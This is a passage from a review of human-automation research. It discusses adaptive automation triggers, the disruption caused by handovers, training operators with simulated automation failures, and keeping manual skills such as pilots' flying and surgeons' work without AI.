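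That is a large improvement, and O'Hara and Higgins treat it as tentative support for adaptive automation. But elsewhere in their review they say that changes on a fixed schedule are not truly adaptive, because they do not respond to the person or the situation. By that definition, one of the two groups did not have adaptive automation. The result is better evidence for having people do the task by hand now and then, which does not require a system that detects when to hand over. During those periods, however, people lose the automation's help while they still have other work to do.

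Designers of an adaptive system also have to decide what triggers a change in the level of automation. Operators prefer to make the change themselves, but this gives them another task when they are busiest. If a drop in performance triggers the change, it comes only after the harm has begun. Measurements of the heart or brain might give earlier warning, but they fluctuate, so the system could keep switching back and forth. Li and colleagues combined operator commands with performance-based triggers in a simulated robot arm task, and people performed better and reported lower workload than with the other arrangements. The experiment covered normal work and did not test failures.

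Switching between levels of automation can disrupt people. Di Nocera and colleagues had students play the video game Tetris by hand or with automatic help, and changes in either direction interrupted their thinking. The changes followed a schedule, so better timing might have reduced the disruption. Still, each handover to the person is a small return to manual control and brings some of the same problems as a failure. O'Hara and Higgins also warn that people may not realise which tasks have become theirs. An adaptive system needs a display that shows people which tasks are theirs, and its designers must count the disruption as part of its routine performance.

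### Training people for failures

Training does not have to reduce routine performance, because people can practise in a simulator and then use the automation as before. Its main drawback is the time it takes. Its value depends on whether it changes what people do when the automation really fails, and experiencing failures seems to help more than being warned about them.

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 people in a process control simulation, where a decision aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. People who had met rare failures of the aid during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice than people who had not, though still not all of it.

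The experiment shows that training can reduce complacency, and the people who checked least were the ones who tended to follow wrong advice. More checking is a step towards better performance when the aid fails, but doesn't guarantee it. Checking also takes time, so it may reduce the aid's benefit in routine use. The effect of training could also fade over months in which the aid works reliably.

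Young's drivers also did better after they had experienced a failure. In the Idaho experiment, employees averaged 15.1 seconds out of range after a pump fault on the first day of testing, and 9.8, 9.0 and 8.1 seconds on the next three days. Their control of the plant after a change of order, the other side of the trade-off, also improved, from 6.1 seconds out of range to 2.4.

Some of this was practice at running the plant. Every employee met the faults, so there was no comparison group that trained without them. The faults were also all problems with the same two pumps, and an employee who has learned to spot a weakening pump may be no better prepared for a faulty sensor. This limits failure training in general, because instructors can rehearse only the failures somebody has thought of.

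Training at several levels of automation may help operators understand its role. In an experiment by Ryser (2003), trainee operators ran a simulated chemical plant mainly by hand, mainly with high automation, or with different levels in different trials. Those who had worked at several levels understood the role of the automation best. O'Hara and Higgins recommend that training also cover how the automation might degrade, what that would look like on the displays, how to move to backup systems and how the crew's roles would change. They report that simulator practice with examples of failures helps operators deal with them, but give no figures.

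Practice without automation is meant to preserve the skill a person needs after noticing a failure. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must keep up their manual flying and keep checking whether automated outputs are reasonable. The article proposes a similar rule for surgeons, who would work without AI often enough to stay competent and have that competence tested periodically.

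The aviation guidance shows what regulators consider prudent, but not how much practice is enough. If surgeons practise without AI on a simulator, no real patient loses whatever help the AI would have provided. Regular tests without AI could also help a hospital detect fading skills before the AI fails.
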